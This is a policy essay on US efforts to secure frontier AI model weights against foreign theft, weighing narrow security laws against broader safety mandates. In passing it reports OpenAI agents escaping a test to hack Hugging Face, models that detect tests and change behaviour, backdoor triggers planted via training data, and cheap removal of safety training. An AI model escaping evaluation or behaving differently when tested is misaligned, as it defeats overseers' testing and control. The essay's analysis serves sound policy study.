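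Neither vote is a good measure of anyone's views on AI. The House bill covered taxes and spending across the government and passed by a single vote, so a Republican who objected only to the moratorium could have stopped it only by helping to defeat the party's main legislation. In the Senate, some of the 99 wanted to override state laws. The moratorium also covered more than safety, and would probably have blocked a state law requiring developers to guard their weights.

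| Lawmaker (all Republicans) | Protecting models | Duties on American developers | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaHood, House | Lead sponsor of H.R. 3919 | His bill included a study of government oversight, with a clause that it authorized no regulation | Voted for the House budget bill |
| Moolenaar, House | Co-sponsor of H.R. 3919 and of Huizenga's distillation bill | Backed the same study | Voted for the House budget bill |
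| Huizenga, House | Lead sponsor of the distillation bill, which seems not to cover weight theft | His bill imposes none | Voted for the House budget bill |
| Young, Senate | Introduced the Senate companion to H.R. 3919 with Mark Kelly | His statement on the bill discusses only foreign adversaries | Voted to remove it |
| Obernolte, House | Not an original sponsor of any of these bills | Co-wrote a draft federal framework for frontier AI | Voted for the House budget bill |
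| Cruz, Senate | Not an original sponsor of any of these bills | Wants federal rules in place of differing state laws | Championed it, then voted to remove it |

The first four have worked to protect American models, but their statements on these bills do not show that they oppose safety mandates. A press release about Chinese theft would not normally cover testing or audits. LaHood and Moolenaar even asked the NSA to consider when the government should help oversee highly advanced AI, a request that a determined opponent of regulation might have avoided. In Senator Mark Kelly's bill announcement, Todd Young said that American leadership in technology "depends on our ability to protect it". Kelly presented the same bill as part of a wider plan for AI that is "safe, transparent, and accountable". The two senators could agree on the text whether or not Young supported the wider plan.

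Jay Obernolte fits the description poorly because he accepts that the federal government should write some rules for AI. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would create a federal framework for increasingly capable AI systems and override state laws on model development for three years, while leaving state laws on the use of AI in place. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the two argued that the President's executive order was insufficient and that lasting rules for frontier AI needed an act of Congress. Obernolte's objection is thus at least partly to state rules.

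Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes Ted Cruz as pushing for federal rules to prevent what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws. His opposition to state regulation is little evidence of his views on weight theft, so he is a poor example of someone who wants to protect American models from foreign rivals and mandate little else.

The same article covers Josh Hawley, a Republican who rejects the second attitude altogether. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that refused to take part, or released its model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day. It would also have to hand over its weights on request. Opponents could object that every handover gives spies another copy to target, though a law could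 reduce that risk by having officials test the model on the developer's own machines.

### The Trump administration's version

This combination is easier to document in the administration's policy than in the record of any of these six lawmakers. The AI Action Plan describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Under the plan, agencies are to look for federal rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding some funds. Axios (2025) judged that the plan let industry move as fast as it wanted in the name of global competition.

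The plan offers commercial developers help in preventing theft but places no new obligations on them. Its short section on protecting commercial and government AI innovations recommends only that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's AI centre work with leading developers to help the companies protect themselves from hackers, insiders and other threats. Elsewhere the plan calls for technical standards for data centres that can resist the most capable states, but these are for military and intelligence use.

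President Trump kept to this approach in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then sets a national policy of protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Most of its specific instructions concern the defence of government computers, a clearinghouse for software flaws and the prosecution of people who use AI to break into systems. The order sets up no programme to protect developers' weights from theft.

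The order's main instruction on frontier models is for agencies to design a classified test of the models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to the Mondaq analysis. The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack, so the administration accepts that American models can be dangerous but has chosen to manage that danger through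 voluntary access.

The access arrangement creates its own theft risk, because it could put a model in government hands before release. The order addresses this by making access subject to requirements on cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements would govern how officials handle a model, but not how the developer guards its own copy.

Congress has been more willing to accept the administration's aims on security than on state laws. In December 2025 Trump and leading Republicans wanted to add preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill. MeriTalk reported that negotiators left it out after strong opposition from both parties. The sections on NSA guidance and Pentagon contracts became law. Members of Congress could evidently support protection against theft without agreeing that states should stop regulating AI.

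### Would companies guard their weights anyway?

An economist who dislikes regulation might ask why the government needs to do anything. The owner of an expensive model has a strong incentive to stop competitors from getting it for free, and knows its own systems better than any official does. If the market already rewards good security, public money and official guidance may achieve little.

The usual reply is that the company does not bear the whole loss. If a foreign army used stolen weights to plan cyberattacks, the developer might not lose any customers. Khanna made a related point in his letters, writing that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so much on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. He does not favor leaving those companies alone, but supporters of this position can accept his premise.

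Suppose a theft of model weights would cost the developer $2 billion and the rest of the country $20 billion, and a $300 million security upgrade would reduce the chance of theft by five percentage points. The upgrade is worth $1.1 billion to the country as a whole, but the developer will not buy it because it is worth only $100 million to the developer itself. Competition can widen this gap between the developer's interest and the country's, because a company that slows its research to improve security may fall behind a less careful rival.

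Some evidence suggests that companies' own incentives have not been enough. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in response to the AI Action Plan that most frontier laboratories remained unprepared to defend against the most capable states. It welcomed the planned standards for military and intelligence data centres and argued that private laboratories needed such protections too. The institute runs a task force on this subject, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but RAND reached a similar view of the highest security level in 2024.

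The reply shows that the country may need more security than companies would choose to buy, but not who should pay for it. A mandate would make the developer in the example spend the $300 million. Opponents of mandates can propose that the government contribute a little over $200 million instead, so that the developer would buy the upgrade willingly. They can compare this with air defence, which governments provide without ordering each factory to buy its own missiles. Free advice from the NSA is a much weaker remedy because it would change the developer's decision only if it cut the upgrade's cost below $100 million.

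The comparison with air defence also helps to separate security from safety. A model released by its developer can harm people other than the developer's customers, so the argument about uncounted losses could justify safety mandates as well. Supporters of this position can answer that when a foreign state steals a model, the American company is the victim, and taxpayers normally pay to protect victims from foreign attack. That answer implies public spending, but neither Section 6601 nor the executive order gives developers money to guard their weights, although the order does seek grants for detecting software flaws.

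## The case for starting with foreign theft and extending the duties later

Some backers of weight security want Washington to regulate American developers far more than it does now. They can support a law aimed at Chinese spies because it would also guard against other dangers and Congress could add to it later. The clearest public statement of this approach, passing one law first and extending it later, concerns a different bill, on AI standards and research. In comments collected by Todd Young's office (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, urged Congress to pass that bill and "follow it up" with legislation on AI's full impact on workers and families.

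### Who wants more than protection against theft

The Democratic sponsors of H.R. 3919 gave much the same reasons as the Republicans. Josh Gottheimer said in a release from his office, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), that the bill would protect American innovation "from espionage and theft". Raja Krishnamoorthi said that the race to develop and safeguard AI would shape the balance of global power. Neither mentioned testing, audits or harm from an American company's own models. They may well favour rules on those subjects, but it is only an inference that they saw the bill as a first step towards them.

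Mark Kelly's position is clearer, since he tied the Senate version to a wider plan for safe and accountable AI. He also spoke of defending American AI from "anyone trying to exploit it", which includes more than foreign states. But he did not say he had focused on the foreign threat to win votes for something larger.

In *Our Priorities*, the advocacy group ARI, which had pressed for Section 1513, calls for better security at AI laboratories to stop adversaries from stealing American intellectual property. It also calls for compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, clear liability for AI agents and protection for whistleblowers, and opposes preemption unless strong federal rules replace the state ones. When ARI endorsed H.R. 3919, its president, Brad Carson, called the bill "the first step toward hardening lab security", as quoted by MacKenzie in *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*.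 Carson did not present the bill as a first step toward safety mandates.

In practice ARI has pursued both at once. In ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026), Carson used national security to argue for government review of frontier models before release. He suggested that the review might extend beyond cyberattacks and weapons to models that replicate themselves or subvert human oversight. He also asked for a statute, because the next president could easily reverse an executive order. Three weeks later President Trump signed an order that made access to new models voluntary. ARI later endorsed a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their models (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*).

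Researchers on laboratory security reach a similar position from the technical side. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, calls a technology secure if nobody can steal it or tamper with it, and safe if it causes no accidents. In his January 2025 essay *Why Security Comes First*, he called security more urgent than safety and thought companies had weaker incentives to provide it. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, made a related case in a February 2024 talk. He guessed that protection against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but he considered securing model weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because it needs no new fundamental science.

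### Controls that work against any intruder

Many measures that hinder foreign spies also hinder other thieves. If fewer employees can reach the weights, an intruder has fewer accounts to hijack and fewer people to bribe. Logs record an unusual transfer whoever started it, and storage on an isolated network keeps out criminals as well as intelligence services. *Foundational Security Practices*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes many ordinary security practices as "no less foundational" for frontier AI than for conventional software.

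Developers' plans reflect this overlap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise of controls that would make theft very difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The company expects to strengthen one set of defences as attackers improve. European law also defines its duties by the asset to be protected. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to prevent unauthorized access, release or theft. The accompanying code of practice also covers misuse by insiders and models that copy themselves out of the provider's control.

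Suppose a law meant to stop Chinese espionage required two authorized employees, using separate accounts, to approve any copying of a model's weights. The rule would apply to anyone who tried to copy the weights.

| Person | What they try to do | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A spy on the developer's staff | Copy the weights for a foreign government | Blocks the copy unless a colleague joins in or approves without checking |
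| A thief working for a criminal group | Copy the weights with one employee's stolen login | Blocks the copy unless the thief also takes over a second account |
| A careless employee | Move the weights to a poorly protected test server | Blocks the copy if the colleague notices the mistake |
| The head of the company | Use the model for an illegal purpose on the company's own servers | None, because nobody copies the weights |

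If the rule means that a theft needs two dishonest employees, it can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose 50 employees can each copy the weights, and each has a 1 per cent chance of turning thief in a given year. Without the rule, the chance that at least one of them can steal the weights is about 39 per cent. With the rule, the chance of a possible theft falls to about 9 per cent, and if the company also cuts the number of employees with access to ten, it falls to about 0.4 per cent. These figures are the same whether the buyer is a government or a criminal gang.

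The two-person approval rule assumes that employees turn dishonest independently of one another. A foreign intelligence service that knew about the rule could try to recruit two people, which most criminals would find harder. An intruder who found a flaw in the approval software could also bypass both employees. The rule therefore works against different attackers, though not equally well. Some controls are narrower. A background check that looked only for ties to China, for example, would miss an employee who needed money to pay a gambling debt.

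The rule's biggest gap is misuse by a company's own leaders. If a chief executive wanted a copy for an improper purpose, two subordinates might approve it because they feared for their jobs. They would still know about the order and could report it, which is one reason to combine security rules with whistleblower protection. If the executive used the model without copying it, the rule would not apply. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, comes closer to covering that case. Its safety duties would apply to models used inside a company as well as to public products, "regardless of who is using them".

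### Safeguards that fail when the weights leak

The second argument is that safety mandates achieve less if developers cannot protect their weights from theft. Anyone running a stolen copy bypasses the developer's filters and account bans, and can often remove the refusals the model learned in training.

Ladish's research group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. Developers have since tried to build stronger protections, including "unlearning", which is meant to make a model resist harmful modification. According to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers could reverse such techniques by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples.

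A government order has the same weakness. If Congress required developers to be able to shut down their models, a shutdown would stop the developer's copies and leave a stolen one running. As Brundage put it, "You can't govern a technology if it won't sit in one place." Monitoring would fail for the same reason. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a government trying to monitor how a model is used has to monitor every running copy. It suggests keeping the weights at a few sites, with security, even against insiders, that another party could verify.

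Thieves are also likely to be less careful than the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that they would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy models safely. Ladish worried that a group willing to steal a powerful model, perhaps because it felt it was losing a race, would be unlikely to follow the owner's precautions against losing control of it. Someone worried mainly about loss of control therefore has a reason to care about Chinese espionage, even if they don't care whether the United States stays ahead.

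Some protection can survive theft if a developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data. A thief would then have to teach the model the missing knowledge as well as remove its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for models with public weights, and filtering should help with stolen models for the same reason. It would probably be less useful against cyberattacks, because a company that sells a programming model cannot easily leave out what a hacker needs to know about software.

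The argument also doesn't show that security must come first. A shutdown requirement would be useful for every model that hadn't been stolen, which as far as the public knows is nearly all closed frontier models. Brundage's reason for putting security first is that secure chips, data centres and personnel clearances take longer to arrange than the gap between model generations, whereas future AI systems may speed up safety research. But he also disliked leaving safety until later and thought that people should work on both. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on an online forum, argues that security good enough to stop the most capable states would also slow safety research a lot.

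### What a security law could leave for later laws

A security mandate could also give the government much of what it would need to enforce a safety mandate. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied security rules in industries such as chemicals, nuclear power and health care. They found that such schemes depend on clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, a means of enforcement, and an institution with enough authority and expertise. Schemes that were weak in any of these had more security gaps.

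RAND's design for a security regulator shares many features with ARI's design for a safety regulator. RAND sketches an institute in the Commerce Department that would inspect developers, receive incident reports and quarterly risk reports, protect whistleblowers and suspend operations in serious cases. ARI's blueprint also has government examiners, incident reports, quarterly filings and whistleblower protection, and it lets senior officials halt a dangerous activity for 72 hours before they must ask a court for more time. Both use the amount of computing used in training to help decide which developers to cover. If the security regulator already existed, Congress could tell its inspectors to examine safety tests as well as access logs, without having to recruit a new staff or decide again which companies count as frontier developers.

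*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing security rules in stages. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their weights and training runs, and those protections could later become "more codified and stricter" as AI became more dangerous. Even the first stage would give officials some information about the companies. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, warns that Chinese hackers could otherwise learn more about unreleased American models than American security officials know.

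Legal wording is easier to reuse than inspectors. A June 2026 amendment borrowed H.R. 3919's description of dangerous systems even though Congress had never enacted the bill. Another amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) that month took its definition of a "covered nation" from existing defence law. It listed theft by such a nation alongside unauthorized copying of weights by anyone, regardless of nationality. A later drafter could keep the item on copying and drop the one on foreign theft.

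The law that Congress passed in December 2025 provides little of this, because its section on NSA guidance includes neither inspections nor a definition of "advanced" AI. The Pentagon may learn to check its suppliers' security, but ARI's blueprint relies mainly on the Commerce Department's AI centre for technical work. Experience gained at the NSA or the Pentagon, some of it classified, might not reach that centre. A proposal from the think tank IFP would help by having defence and intelligence agencies and the Commerce centre agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test those guidelines in a government facility.

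Congress could also build the institution directly. The draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give the Commerce centre a basis in law and authorize $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If the draft passed, a weight-security law would be less necessary for building expertise, but the centre would still need power to inspect and penalize companies.

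### Would Congress ever widen the law?

A law written to stop Chinese spies may never be extended to other duties. Some legislators would support it because it required no testing or audits, and they would vote against adding them. Once the law passed, supporters of wider rules could no longer demand a testing requirement in return for their votes on it. Developers might then cite the law as proof that the government already regulated frontier AI.

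Supporters can reply that withholding the security law gives leverage only if opponents of testing want that law enough to accept testing in exchange. If they would rather drop the whole bill, holding out for a wider one leaves the country with neither security rules nor testing. A narrow law would also be useful even if Congress never extended it. The two-person rule would still stop criminals, and safeguards on the developer's service would still depend on secure weights. Of the three arguments, only the one about building institutions depends on a later Congress acting.

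Examples from other industries show that one regulatory scheme can cover both safety and security, or security alone, but they do not show that a law against theft tends to grow into a safety law. Mitch and colleagues describe nuclear regulation as covering both the safety and the security of power plants, while the federal anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants were meant to prevent sabotage, theft and misuse.

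The best evidence for the reply would be a later statute that gave safety duties to a regulator Congress had created for security, passed with votes from members who had previously supported only the security law. Members citing the security law as a reason to reject further duties would favour the objection. The introduction of wider bills is weak evidence. Several were circulating by September 2026, including a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But the shutdown bill that ARI endorsed followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Its sponsors could have introduced it even if Congress had never discussed Chinese theft.

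In July 2026 Illinois enacted both kinds of duty in a single act, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The act sets safety, transparency and cybersecurity requirements for large frontier developers, and will require them to protect their weights from theft and tampering from January 2027. Democrats control the Illinois legislature, so the act is a poor guide to what a divided Congress would accept. If a similar federal bill attracted as many Republicans as the narrow bills have, there would have been little need to start with foreign theft.

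## The case that the foreign-adversary framing does harm or leaves out too much

Some critics think that using talk of foreign enemies to win votes does harm. The plan to start with foreign theft and add other duties later assumes that it is harmless. Most of these critics write about AI competition in general and say little about weight security, and much of their case therefore applies to weight-security laws only where those laws have similar effects.

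### Harm from models that nobody has stolen

A law against foreign theft doesn't prevent a model from going wrong on its developer's own servers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers in a race to build AI that outperforms people: a rival could win, the race could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of the technology. They call any analysis that ignores the third danger "drastically incomplete".

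They argue that developers could lose control of a model without anyone stealing it. Training rewards a system for doing what its trainers want, but the trainers learn little about why it does so. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, so the system might behave differently in use. Some current models can also detect tests and adjust their behaviour, which makes the tests less reliable. Nobody had stolen the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI was running them in its own evaluation at the time.

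Experts disagree about how likely a disaster is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote another researcher who concludes that it is hard to be very confident either that such systems pose a large threat to human survival or that they pose none. The survey measures opinion, and power-seeking AI might do limited damage, but the case for guarding against state theft of weights also rests on a forecast.

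Customers can also do harm using a developer's ordinary service. Toner told senators that people misuse AI for cyberattacks, scams and child sexual abuse material, and that the leading American companies have had mixed success in preventing this. Other subjects get even less attention in Congress. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, noted that the Obernolte-Trahan draft focuses on catastrophic risks and does not address discrimination by AI models or the use of copyrighted work in training.

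Supporters can reply that national security covers more than foreign enemies. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, counts loss of control over AI as a national security threat. He proposes that developers prepare a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model and report incidents to a government agency afterwards. Zweifel-Keegan also says national security concerns weakened Congress's hands-off approach to AI.

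Attention to Chinese theft has not kept Congress from discussing other dangers. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The critics are clearly right that a theft law leaves out a great deal, but they have less evidence that it makes the other dangers harder to address.

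### Race talk and caution

A more serious charge is that talk of a race makes American developers less careful. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that either an actual race or the narrative of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. The narrative can have these effects even if it is false, because a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to start racing too.

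In later work, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time to make AI safe, diverts money and staff from safety research, and makes it harder for the United States and China to do that research together. Even developers who want to be careful will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide what happens. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that winning may bring less than racers think, since they doubt the winner could dominate the losers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people.) They conclude that cooperation would deliver most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk.

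China also may not be running the race that American politicians describe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that AI+, China's main national plan for AI, does not mention AGI. The plan aims to spread AI through industry and help with an ageing population. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI, and a government may not publish its most ambitious plans.

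In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) called the country's incentives to steal American AI "mixed". Chinese officials worry that a foreign model may carry its designers' political views or a hidden trigger. American researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant such a trigger. A spy agency might still want the weights, but it would have to consider these risks.

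Companies have used the AI race with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. Transformer reported that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the general pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which everyone says they support responsible AI but concrete limits keep getting postponed or diluted. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If she is right, both sponsors of weight-security bills and lobbyists who want no safety rules at all have a good reason to talk about China.

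Some supporters of the bills on model theft describe AI development as a race with China. When the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed Bill Huizenga's distillation bill, it said the country was in "a global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party". It is harder to show that such statements make anyone less careful. Transformer reported one anecdote, in which a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the American AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Such statements have not prevented all cooperation, since the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI.

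Supporters of weight security have a better reply: theft could itself make a race worse. An American developer with a nine-month lead, for example, could spend four months on extra safety work and still be five months ahead if its weights are secure. If it believes that a rival has just copied its newest model, every month of caution may put it a month behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point in 2024 when he wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right.

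Rendall and colleagues answer that nothing guarantees the country would use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. A secure lead might also frighten China, and states have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Some analysts think espionage would make any advantage in AI short-lived. If China could steal the newest American model, it would have less reason to fear being left behind. Theft might therefore slow the race by easing that fear, though it might also speed it up in another way.

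The outcome depends largely on how developers use the extra time that security gives them. Securing a developer's weights makes it more careful if it would use a safe lead to test its models, but not if it would use that lead to get further ahead. A theft law leaves that choice to the company. People who accept the racing argument therefore have a reason to support safety duties alongside weight security, but little reason to leave weights unprotected.

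### What it means to call something a security threat

Critics of security language often draw on the theory of securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to the theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience agrees. The government can then take measures that people would not accept in ordinary politics, and opponents find it harder to ask about costs or alternatives.

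E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a chapter from an introductory textbook, describes how such a claim usually works. The speaker names a threat, warns of a point of no return and offers a way out. If the audience rejects the claim, it remains only a "securitising move". The threat may be real. The textbook's example is the Islamic State group, which organized attacks in Europe. Scholars use the theory to study how leaders came to describe those attacks as war, and what that description allowed them to do.

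Nobody seems to have applied securitization theory to weight theft, but *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies it to AI and treats visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as one result of securitization. The paper argues that abstract threats are easier to securitize because people have no experience that contradicts them. This applies to weight theft, which hardly any member of the public has encountered.

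In a statement on his distillation bill, Huizenga called it "critical" to stop China from stealing American cyber capabilities and described distillation attacks as "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion and theft", according to Bloomberg.

| What the theory looks for | What Huizenga's statement and bill contain | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Something to protect | American intellectual property and the cyber capabilities of American models | Good |
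| A threat to its survival | Coercion and theft by China | Partial, since he describes serious harm but not national survival |
| A point of no return | Prevention is "critical", but he gives no deadline or final chance | Weak |
| Exceptional measures | Possible sanctions under the President's emergency economic powers | Partial, since presidents use these powers often |
| An audience that agrees | A unanimous vote in the House Foreign Affairs Committee | Good in the committee, untested elsewhere |

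The emergency powers come from a 1977 law that requires a president to first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. That sounds very much like what the theory describes, but presidents have used the law for decades to impose routine sanctions, and Huizenga's bill would permit the use of these powers without requiring it.

Huizenga's bill also went through a committee in the usual way, and industry groups objected to it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written by a supporter, notes that the government normally bases sanctions on records it does not disclose, often including classified intelligence. The bill would add a public list of attackers and regular reports to Congress, which would bring more of the sanctions process into ordinary politics.

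So Huizenga made a securitizing move, but a mild one, and his bill leaves much of normal politics in place. A supporter could accept this analysis and still vote for the bill, because the theory doesn't address whether sanctions would work or whether the harm justifies them. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which studies AI policy in the United States, Europe and China, finds that the theory explains well why AI is on the security agenda but offers limited insight into how governments then put security into practice. For a developer, the difference between voluntary NSA guidance and a binding contract term may matter far more than the speeches that led to either.

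### Secrecy and who gets to decide

Security policy tends to move decisions out of public view. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing encourages secrecy, which hinders proper public debate about the risks of advanced AI. *High vs. Low AGI* adds that security agencies can classify information, restrict who takes part in strategic programmes and control how the issue is presented. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the arms-race framing also helps American AI companies win patronage from their own government and perhaps from other governments. A few agencies and companies could then settle questions that affect everyone else.

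These writers discuss AI policy in general, but the American measures on model theft already show some of what worries them. The NSA can classify its Section 6601 guidance, the intelligence committees wrote a classified annex, and Executive Order 14409 calls for classified testing of frontier models. The public may therefore be unable to find out what the NSA recommended, whether any developer followed the advice, or how dangerous the government thinks a model is.

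Some of this secrecy is necessary. If the NSA published a list of weak points in a developer's network, thieves could use it. But the government could keep those details secret and still publish the number of attempted thefts, the share of developers that meet a given security level and the main results of safety tests. Congress could therefore have kept H.R. 3919's requirement for a public report without helping spies.

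The critics also worry about what a government or company could do with a powerful model that nobody else has. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build such AI first partly because he feared it could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Strong protection for weights would make a monopoly easier to keep and would do little to restrain the people lawfully in charge of the model.

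Security rules might also reduce the number of companies at the frontier. A guarded, isolated network costs about the same whether a company has a hundred customers or a hundred million, so the expense is hardest for small developers to bear. Congress can reduce this problem by applying strict rules only to the most capable models. Few companies can afford to train those models anyway, so security rules would probably be a minor cause of concentration.

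### Open weights and outside research

Rules against foreign access can also burden people who have stolen nothing. Just Security calls the industry's worries about Huizenga's bill legitimate. If the government blacklisted a Chinese AI company, American cloud providers and other intermediaries would have to screen their customers for links to it. Full sanctions would also affect payments, hosting and licences, and would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on freely published Chinese models. Just Security recommends that the government soften the effect by giving companies time to adjust and licensing some transactions.

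These burdens come from sanctions on foreign companies, and a duty to guard weights would create different ones. If a law required large developers to prevent foreign access to their weights, they could no longer publish them. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting weights that a developer chooses to release. The Biden administration included such an exemption in its short-lived January 2025 export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

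An exemption may be hard to defend for long, though, if lawmakers come to put the American lead ahead of a developer's right to publish. Jensen testified before the House Judiciary Committee that Congress had to protect American innovation "without sacrificing the very openness and creativity that makes it possible". He also warned that failing to protect innovators risked "ceding the century" to the Chinese Communist Party.

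Academic researchers depend on published weights because they can study how these models work inside and retrain them without asking the developer, so they would lose a lot if the exemption disappeared. Rules on distillation could affect them too. The wording of Huizenga's bill might cover a Swiss university group that trained a small research model on an American system's answers, against the company's terms, although FDD Action says the bill separates lawful activity from theft. The government would probably have no interest in punishing the group, but the group's lawyers might still tell it to stop.

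### Foreign-born staff and the China Initiative

A company that fears Chinese spies may start to distrust its Chinese employees. This argument comes from the wider debate over research security, and its main evidence is the Justice Department's China Initiative. Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the programme in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, hacking and the theft of trade secrets. It also directed prosecutors to look for people in laboratories and universities who might be passing technology to China.

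The initiative did catch spies. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal trade secrets from American aviation companies. But in many of its cases, prosecutors accused university scientists of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for American grants, which may be a crime but is not theft. They charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later because they could no longer prove it. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury failed to agree on a verdict.

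The department had never defined what made a case part of the initiative, so in December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* published its own count of 77 cases. Only about a quarter included charges of economic espionage or trade secret theft. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. The conviction figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because some cases were still open and some of the accused hackers were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. The programme's shift from cases about theft to cases about grant forms is harder to excuse.

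Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen ended the Justice Department's China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no racial bias in the department's decisions, but he thought grouping cases under China's name had helped create a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China and treated people with ties to the country differently. The department replaced the initiative with a strategy that covered several hostile states and required closer supervision of cases about grant disclosures. In September 2024 the House passed, mostly with Republican votes, a bill to create a similar programme, but the bill did not become law.

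By then the initiative had frightened many researchers who had done nothing wrong. For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and roughly six in ten said they had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could well be lower. Even so, a country that drives away AI researchers loses their future work, and a rival may gain it without stealing anything.

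The record is strong evidence against programmes that single out one country's people, but weaker evidence against securing model weights. Neither H.R. 3919 nor Section 1513 requires developers to treat employees differently based on where they were born, and controls such as the two-person rule apply to all employees. Prosecutors were also able to pursue AI theft without the China Initiative. They charged Linwei Ding in 2024, two years after it ended.

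Supporters are right that foreign ties sometimes matter. An intelligence service can threaten an employee's relatives abroad, and the government considers such pressure when it grants security clearances. A company would be careless to ignore this risk, but it can ask about pressure from any foreign government, limit access according to the job and let employees challenge a decision against them. A company that stopped hiring Chinese researchers would still be at risk from the rest of its staff, and those it turned away could take their knowledge of model training to a competitor in Beijing.

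## Does cross-party support hold when the duties fall on American developers?

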